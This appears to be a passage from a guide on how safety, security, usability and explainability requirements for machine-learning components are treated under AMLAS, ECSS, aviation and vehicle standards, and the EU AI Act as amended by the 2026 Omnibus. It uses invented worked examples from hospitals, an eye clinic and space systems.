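ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) adopts EASA's definition of explainability for European space projects. ECSS is the standards organisation of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. Its software standard lists ten characteristics of good software, with "suitability for safety", security and usability listed separately. The handbook adds characteristics for ML models, including explainability, robustness and resilience. A missing explanation can therefore be a quality problem in a space project even if it endangers nobody.

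The ECSS handbook excludes Category A software, which covers life-critical functions, so a team cannot use the handbook to justify an ML component on which an astronaut's life depends.

Its advice on performance also needs a hazard analysis beside it. As a rule of thumb, ECSS recommends an F1 score above 0.9, though it adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application and its criticality. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

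F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A debris detector that never raised a false alarm but missed 18% of the objects would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.82, which gives an F1 score of just over 0.90. It would pass the rule of thumb, but a satellite that relied on it to avoid collisions might need much higher recall.

### What the EU AI Act calls a safety component

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, an AI system in the field of regulated products is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or a regulated product itself, such as some medical software. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment.

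A component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that controls when lift doors close. It is a safety component even if the manufacturer intended it only to make the lift efficient, because a malfunction could injure someone. An AI system that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component, because its failure would endanger nobody.

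The part of the Act's definition about failure is close to the AMLAS test, because both depend on whether something going wrong could lead to harm. The Act's wording is broader in that it covers property, so the limit that protected a delivery vehicle's cargo, for example, would be easier to link to safety under the Act than under a definition restricted to people. But it is also narrower, because a correct output that a nurse misreads is not obviously a failure of the component. A team that used the legal definition to select its safety requirements might therefore overlook hazards that begin with correct outputs.

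### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition by keeping both ways of qualifying and adding a clause that ties the safety function to the component's intended purpose. That purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and it is determined by the manufacturer, which the Act calls the "provider".

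Three new paragraphs in Article 6 add detail:

- AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are not safety components.
- Despite this exclusion, an AI system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- A product that needs third-party assessment solely because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health or safety, does not meet the second condition for high-risk status.

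The amendment changes little for a dangerous component such as a lift door controller. A manufacturer might argue that its controller only improves efficiency, but the second paragraph would still make it a safety component. The amendment helps makers of systems whose failure would be merely inconvenient more. The European Parliament and Council say the old definition was too unclear and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified.

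The amendment may narrow the definition where only property is at stake. The general definition still mentions property, but the paragraph that overrides the exclusion mentions only health and safety. An AI system used solely to save energy, whose failure could spoil goods but hurt nobody, might now fall outside the definition. That depends on whether protecting the goods counts as a "non-safety related" aspect of its use, which the amendment does not settle.

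The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as some in employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Previously, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) date from May, two months before Parliament and the Council signed the amendment, so manufacturers should check any advice in them against the new definition.

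### Components used only for cybersecurity

The AI Act's recitals explain its rules but impose no duties of their own. One of them, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components. At a waterworks, a system that monitors water pressure could be a safety component, but one that only looks for intruders on the computer network would not be, even if an intruder could change the pressure.

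Under AMLAS, by contrast, a minimum detection rate for the network monitor would be a safety requirement if the hazard analysis assumed that the monitor would detect an attacker before the pressure became dangerous. The recital only affects whether the monitor has to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so it does not prevent the waterworks from treating the detection rate as a safety requirement. The pressure system itself still has to be secure if it uses AI and is high-risk.

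The recital concerns critical infrastructure, and the position for consumer products has been less clear. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a pre-Omnibus Commission document that would have treated AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. The new paragraph on third-party assessment appears to exclude a device that needs one only because of security risks that cannot affect health or safety. The exclusion would not apply if an attacker could use a security weakness to overheat the device's battery.

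### Duties that do not depend on a hazard

Once a system is high-risk, its provider has to meet a set of requirements that includes these:

- Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.
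- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Omnibus did not amend these three articles. Safety is one of their purposes, and human oversight in particular is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But a provider must meet the transparency duty even if it shows that unclear outputs would not contribute to a hazard. Under the Act, danger mainly determines which systems the duties cover, whereas under AMLAS it determines which of a component's requirements belong in the safety argument.

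Most of the Act's articles do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, whose product laws are listed in Section B of its Annex I. The European Parliament and Council expect those laws to incorporate corresponding requirements in due course. The makers of the stop-sign detector would therefore find their binding requirements in vehicle law, while a manufacturer of diagnostic software, which falls under Section A, has to comply with the Act itself.

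The table compares the documents. "Through a hazard" means that the property becomes part of safety only if it contributes to a hazard.

| Document | Security | Usability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Through a hazard | Through a hazard | Through a hazard |
| General functional safety (TR 5469 and TS 22440) | Through a hazard | Through a hazard | Through a hazard |
| Road vehicles (ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800) | Separate standard | Partly by definition, as foreseeable misuse | Through a hazard |
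| Aviation (EASA guidance) | Separate assessment | Separate, under human factors | Separate |
| Space (ECSS) | Separate quality | Separate quality | Separate quality |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Separate duty | Separate duty, mainly under human oversight | Separate duty, under transparency |

A property classed as separate from safety can still become a safety requirement if a lack of it could create a hazard. For example, a medical device maker would assess the usability of a sepsis alert under IEC 62366-1 because a use error could harm a patient. The maker would also have to meet the Act's oversight duty.

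### A requirement that AMLAS excludes and the law imposes

If the manufacturer of the eye clinic's retinal system sells it in the EU and it needs a third-party assessment as a medical device, the system is high-risk in its own right, so nobody has to decide whether it is a safety component.

An attacker might be able to find out whose scans the developers used for training. ML models are often more confident about examples they have seen before, so the attacker could submit a person's scan and look at the confidence score. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time, if half of the scans submitted came from the training data. The team might write this requirement, with an invented threshold:

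> An attacker who can submit scans and see the system's scores shall identify whether a scan was in the training data in no more than 55% of cases.

The team finds no hazard when it applies the nine-step test. A successful attack would harm a patient's privacy but would not change the referrals, the tissue maps or the clinicians' decisions. The team therefore leaves the requirement out of the ML safety requirements and records why.

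Article 15 still applies. It lists confidentiality attacks, data poisoning and altered inputs among the AI-specific weaknesses that providers must address where appropriate. The Act does not specify the 55% limit, so the manufacturer could choose another measure, such as hiding the confidence scores. But the manufacturer could not ignore the attack merely because it would not cause any patient to go blind.

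The privacy requirement can also create a new safety requirement. One way to protect patients' data is to add random noise during training so that the model retains less about any single scan, but this can make the model less accurate, especially on rare diseases. If the noise raised the share of urgent cases the model missed from 2% to 3%, the model would miss 10 more of every 1,000. The safety team therefore needs to set a limit on that share and test the model again after developers add the noise. If the model exceeds the limit, the manufacturer has to find another way to protect the data, because it must meet both requirements.

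The legal source of this duty could change before the duty starts to apply in August 2028. Under the Omnibus, the Commission has to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. Products that fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if they fulfil that act's security requirements and the conditions attached. The act does not cover medical devices, so the retinal system's manufacturer cannot use this route.

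### Are the differences of substance or of labelling?

Many of the differences between sectors are only differences in labelling, because developers would build and test the same thing under either approach. For example, a car may be required to load a model file only if its digital signature is valid. An AMLAS team would treat this as a safety requirement on the component, while a security team would derive it under ISO/SAE 21434. In both cases, the car rejects an altered file. The label mainly affects who reviews the evidence and which document contains it, but if each team assumes the other is testing the signature check, nobody will test it.

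In another example, the Omnibus moved the EU's machinery law from Section A to Section B, so the AI Act's main duties no longer apply directly to machines with AI safety components. But the European Parliament and Council require the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. If the new requirements closely match the AI Act's, robot manufacturers will have to do much the same work under the machinery law.

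AMLAS and the Act differ in substance on the privacy requirement. Under AMLAS alone, the manufacturer could weigh the requirement against cost or speed and decide not to protect the training data. The Act requires the manufacturer to address the risk, because the Act also protects fundamental rights and so covers harms that a safety case does not.

The legal duties also leave gaps that AMLAS would not. An AI system can be dangerous without being high-risk under the Act, for example if it has none of the stand-alone uses that the Act lists and is part of a regulated product that does not need third-party assessment. The product's manufacturer would still have to control the hazard, but Articles 13 to 15 would not apply.

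Even where these requirements apply, a provider might meet them without making the system safe enough. In the ventilator example, the hospital needed doctors to reject at least 75% of the model's wrong predictions of readiness. The manufacturer could supply clear instructions, an explanation with every prediction and a button to override it, and a reviewer might accept these as adequate transparency and oversight. If doctors then rejected only 40% of the wrong predictions, 36 of every 1,000 predictions of readiness would lead doctors to remove a breathing tube too early, but the hospital could tolerate only 15. The Act requires effective oversight but gives no figure, so the manufacturer and the hospital have to derive one from the hazard analysis and test it with doctors.

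## What becomes of requirements that matter for acceptance but not for safety?

The law required the retinal system's manufacturer to protect its training data, although no hazard depended on that protection. Other requirements are tied to neither a law nor a hazard, but people may refuse to use a component that fails to meet them. Note 7 of AMLAS says that soft constraints such as interpretability may be crucial to acceptance.

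A component can meet every performance target and still be refused. A hospital can decline to buy it, a regulator can withhold approval, and a patient can ask for a human decision instead. Refusal is harder to see when a nurse leaves the software running but mutes its alerts or clicks through each warning without reading it, because the hospital's records will still show the system in use.

This makes it tempting to present an acceptance requirement as a safety requirement. For explanations, that argument rests on three claims that each need their own evidence: people want explanations, explanations will make them use the component, and using it will mean fewer patients come to harm.

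### From wanting explanations to preventing harm

The evidence that people want explanations includes work from the AI Airlock, a programme in which MHRA and manufacturers explore how regulation applies to AI medical devices. At the March 2025 workshop on explainability, MHRA heard that different groups want different things:

| Who | What they want to know | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | How the model works | To fix it when something goes wrong |
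| Regulators | How the model behaves across all its predictions | To check that it meets safety standards and predict failures |
| Clinicians | Why it gave this output for this patient | To decide whether to accept or override it |
| Patients | How somebody reached a decision about their health, in plain language | To trust the decision and give informed consent |

Only the clinicians' reason for wanting an explanation involves a person stopping a wrong output before it does harm. Patients have a claim to an explanation even if it would not change their treatment. But academics at the workshop had met users who did not want one and would adopt a system on its performance alone.

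MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) includes a survey of 16 clinicians for a cancer decision-support system called OncoFlow. Twelve rated understanding an AI system's reasoning as extremely important. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. Nobody wanted the system to leave out its uncertainty, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation that came without reasoning. The sample is too small for precise figures. Even if it were random, 12 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to over 90%.

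The survey also measured only what clinicians say they prefer, so the other 15 might still follow an unexplained recommendation on a busy day. In another Airlock project, 19 trainee general practitioners tried SmartGuideline, which answers clinical questions from official guidelines. Most (83%) found its answers moderately or strongly explainable, but MHRA notes that this did not establish how much explanation clinicians need before they trust a system.

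The claim that explanations increase use has less support. Experiments have often found that people accept more advice when it is explained, but the researchers showed participants the advice and gave them no option to mute it for a month. Ward staff may also refuse to use a system for reasons unrelated to explanations. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained about the number of them, and adding an explanation to each alert would have given the nurses more to read.

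More use does not always reduce harm, either. FAMOS, a monitoring dashboard from the company Newton's Tree, tracks how often clinicians agree with an AI system. A test on 180 reports at two hospital sites revealed a pattern of over-reliance at one of them. MHRA lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and level of experience as contributing factors. This was a small feasibility study, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But at that hospital, an explanation that persuaded clinicians to agree with the system more often could have made patients less safe.

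### An alert that staff switch off

Suppose an ML component warns hospital staff about dangerous overdoses in prescriptions. The figures here are invented. Doctors write 50 prescriptions with dangerous overdoses a year. A pharmacist's check stops 30, and the other 20 reached patients before the alert was introduced. The alert catches 75% of those 20, so 5 still reach patients.

Let *u* be the share of prescriptions for which the alert is switched on. If errors are spread evenly across the wards, the number of overdoses that reach patients each year is

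20 − 15*u*.

The hazard analysis sets a limit of 8 overdoses a year reaching patients, so *u* must be at least 0.8. But staff distrust the alert, and wards that handle 40% of prescriptions switch it off. This lowers *u* to 0.6, and 11 overdoses a year reach patients. The risk in those wards returns to its original level, even though the model is unchanged and would still pass all its tests.

The safety requirement is that the alert covers at least 80% of prescriptions, and an explanation is one possible way to achieve that. If a trial showed that explanations raised *u* to 0.85, overdoses would fall to about 7 and the hospital could rely on explanations. If *u* rose only to 0.7, there would still be 9 or 10 overdoses, and the hospital would need something else, such as fewer false alarms. It could also remove the off switch, but staff can ignore an alert they cannot turn off, so the hospital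 should count a prescription as covered only if somebody reads the alert.

Now suppose that false alerts delay correct doses, and that at full use these delays would harm 4 patients a year. Added to the 5 remaining overdoses, that makes 9. If the limit of 8 covers both kinds of harm, the total would exceed it even at full use. Adding an explanation to increase use would not solve the problem, because the alert itself would have to improve.

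Switching off the alert is more dangerous if the hospital has come to depend on it. Suppose that the hospital saved money by ending the pharmacist's check. Wards with the alert would then miss a quarter of the 50 dangerous prescriptions, and wards without it would miss all of them. At *u* = 0.6, the total would be

0.6 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 50 = 27.5,

which is more than the 20 overdoses a year that reached patients before the hospital had an alert.

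### An explanation that changes no hazard

The eye clinic might use another ML component to book routine check-ups. The component chooses from dates and sites that clinicians have already approved for each patient. The clinic wants it to tell patients why they were offered a particular site, and to let them ask staff for a different one.

To apply the nine-step test, the team supposes that the component gives no explanation. Some patients will be annoyed, but every appointment offered is clinically acceptable, and anyone who cannot attend can still phone to rearrange. The team finds no hazard and leaves the explanation out of the safety case.

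The clinic still has good reasons to explain the component's decisions. It is courteous, and a patient who learns that the component relied on an old address can have the mistake corrected. But if the component also decided which patients were urgent, a patient who successfully challenged a wrong decision might avoid losing their sight, so the explanation could be a safety requirement.

### Does a lost benefit count as harm?

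If the hospital had never installed the overdose alert, 15 more patients a year would have received an overdose. People disagree about whether not having the alert would count as a safety problem.

One view is that a requirement for an alert to catch overdoses would count as a safety requirement, because an overdose is just as bad for the patient whether a component caused it or could have prevented it. A safety team that counted only the harm a component causes would rate an alert as safest when it was switched off. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance*, which covers digital mental health technologies, makes a related point about ethics. Duties not to harm people often set only a minimum standard, since a service can avoid harming people without helping anyone, and there are also duties to benefit people, especially the most disadvantaged.

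The opposing view is that safety would have no clear limits if it included the benefits lost when people don't use a product. A high price, a late release or a dull advertisement can reduce the use of a beneficial product, but few people would call these hazards. Counting lost benefits could also hide injuries. A component that injured 5 patients and saved 15 would have a better net total than one that injured nobody and saved 9, but the 5 injured patients might reasonably object to that ranking.

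Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, keep benefits and harms in separate parts of the argument, then ask who is affected by each. This is better than combining them into a single total because it shows whether one group takes the risks while another gets the benefits.

A team can usually decide where a requirement belongs, without settling the wider disagreement, by checking whether the safety case relies on the component to reduce a risk. If the hazard analysis relies on the alert to keep overdoses at or below 8, switching it off is the failure of a safety measure on either view. If the hospital can justify tolerating 20 overdoses and treats the alert as an improvement on that, its use belongs in an argument about benefits. The hospital cannot claim the lower risk in its safety case and then leave use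 of the alert to staff preference.

### Where to argue for the excluded requirements

An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can support a claim about a different property. A security case might argue that outsiders cannot read the clinic's booking records, and a usability case might argue that staff can change an appointment within two minutes. Some buyers already ask for separate evidence. The Alan Turing Institute describes the NHS assessment form for digital products as having separate sections for clinical safety, data protection, technical security and interoperability. The form had no section on fairness or explainability when the Institute described it, but the current version may differ.

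Requirements about fairness, autonomy and transparency can go into an ethics argument. Porter and colleagues' pattern, called PRAISE, has a top-level claim that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context. Four principles support this claim, with transparency in a supporting role. For the booking component, the team would have to answer questions such as these:

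- *Beneficence.* Which patients get earlier or more convenient appointments?
- *Non-maleficence.* Could the component cause unjustified harm, including loss of privacy or discrimination?
- *Autonomy.* Can patients refuse the offered site and reach a person who has the power to change it?
- *Justice.* Are the benefits, remaining risks and limits on choice shared fairly, or do patients without cars get the most distant sites?
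- *Transparency.* Do people have enough information about both the component and the decisions that its makers took?

Physical safety is one part of non-maleficence in PRAISE, so the ethics argument overlaps with the safety case. The team does not have to repeat the work, because Goal Structuring Notation lets one argument refer to a claim in another.

Ethical acceptability is different from acceptance. Porter and colleagues define a use as ethically acceptable if the people it affects could not *reasonably* reject it, and note that anyone can in fact object to anything. Staff may therefore switch off an alert even when the ethics argument for it is sound, and patients may accept an unfair booking system because they don't know that others get better appointments. A team that needs to know whether people will use its component has to measure use.

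In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) combine PRAISE with York's methods for whole systems (SACE) and ML components (AMLAS), and add a separate argument for general-purpose models. They say that explainability and similar issues must be linked to established safety practices, such as hazard-oriented requirements, to be meaningful in a safety context, which is consistent with Note 7. But they say that safety should not unjustifiably compromise values such as fairness and autonomy. In the overdose example, the hospital might increase use of the alert by disciplining staff who override it. The safety case could show fewer overdoses, but the hospital would still have to justify the pressure on clinicians' judgement in the ethics argument. That pressure could also become a safety problem, because Habli and colleagues note that people who do not feel safe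 to disagree with an AI system cannot oversee it properly.

The Alan Turing Institute offers a more detailed pattern for explainability, based partly on workshops about digital mental health products. It distinguishes between explaining an outcome, such as why a patient was offered a particular site, and explaining how people designed and managed the system. The argument has four parts: transparency and accountability, responsible project governance, informed and autonomous decisions, and sustainable impact. The Institute recommends a statement of funding and conflicts of interest under the first part, which participants with experience of these products considered important for trust. This statement may affect whether somebody chooses to use the product, although it cannot change the model's output.

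Porter and colleagues discuss Munn's objection that ethical principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless, because they use vague terms, have little connection with engineering practice and lack enforcement. The PRAISE pattern deals with the vagueness fairly well by defining its terms and providing a place to argue about trade-offs. It deals less well with enforcement, because it relies on regulators increasingly using ethical frameworks when they approve systems. Its worked example is an imaginary robotaxi service, and the pattern still needs testing on real cases, which the paper leaves to later work.

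### The cost of either label

Calling every requirement a safety requirement weakens the safety case, because testers and reviewers have less time for each claim. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted this risk.

But a requirement outside the safety case may lose its funding and authority. In many organisations, a safety engineer can stop a release, while a designer who objects to a missing explanation cannot. When a project runs late, managers will cut the work that nobody has the power to defend. This gives people a reason to call their requirement a safety requirement even when they cannot name a hazard, which further dilutes the set of safety requirements.

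The solution is to stop using the safety label as the only source of authority. Every excluded requirement that the organisation intends to keep should have an owner, a test, a budget and somebody who can refuse a release that fails it. To its record of why it left the requirement out of the safety case, the team should add what would make it reconsider:

| Excluded requirement | Where the team argues for it | Why it is not in the safety case | What would reopen the decision |
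|---|---|---|---|
| Tell patients why they were offered a site | Ethics argument | Patients who cannot attend will rearrange | More missed appointments |
| Offer distant sites equally often to all groups | Ethics argument | All sites provide the same care | Worse eye health in one group |
| Keep booking records confidential | Security case | A leak does not change anyone's care | Evidence that attackers could use the records to cancel appointments |
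| Let staff change a booking within two minutes | Usability case | A slow change is only an inconvenience | Staff give up before completing changes |

This record makes it harder to add requirements without a reason, because somebody has to fill in the third column. It also protects the excluded requirements, because a manager who wants to cut one can see which assumption would then need checking.

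A review trigger needs a threshold that chance alone will rarely cross. Suppose patients normally miss 6% of their check-ups, and the clinic reviews the explanation requirement if the figure exceeds 8% in any month. With 1,000 appointments a month, chance alone would trigger a review less than once in 100 months. With 100 appointments, it would do so about one month in seven, and staff would soon stop taking the reviews seriously. A small clinic should therefore combine several months of data. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) similarly advises that performance thresholds should be clinically meaningful as well as statistically detectable.

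The MHRA found that users may check outputs less carefully as they get used to an accurate system, so human oversight may become less effective over a device's life. A team that excluded a requirement because it expected clinicians to catch the errors should therefore review that decision at regular intervals, even if nobody has measured or reported a problem.

A change of use should also trigger a review. TORTUS, a product in the second phase of the Airlock, turns speech in consultations into text. One question in the project was when such a tool begins to influence clinical decisions, for instance by suggesting diagnostic codes. A hospital might reasonably decide that explainability is not a safety requirement for a note-taking tool, but it would have to repeat the nine-step test before using the same tool to suggest diagnoses.

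Somebody also has to act when a trigger is reached. In the pilot, the MHRA found that dashboards could flag problems when nobody was sure who should respond. The record should therefore name the person who will investigate and give them the authority to move the requirement into the safety case.
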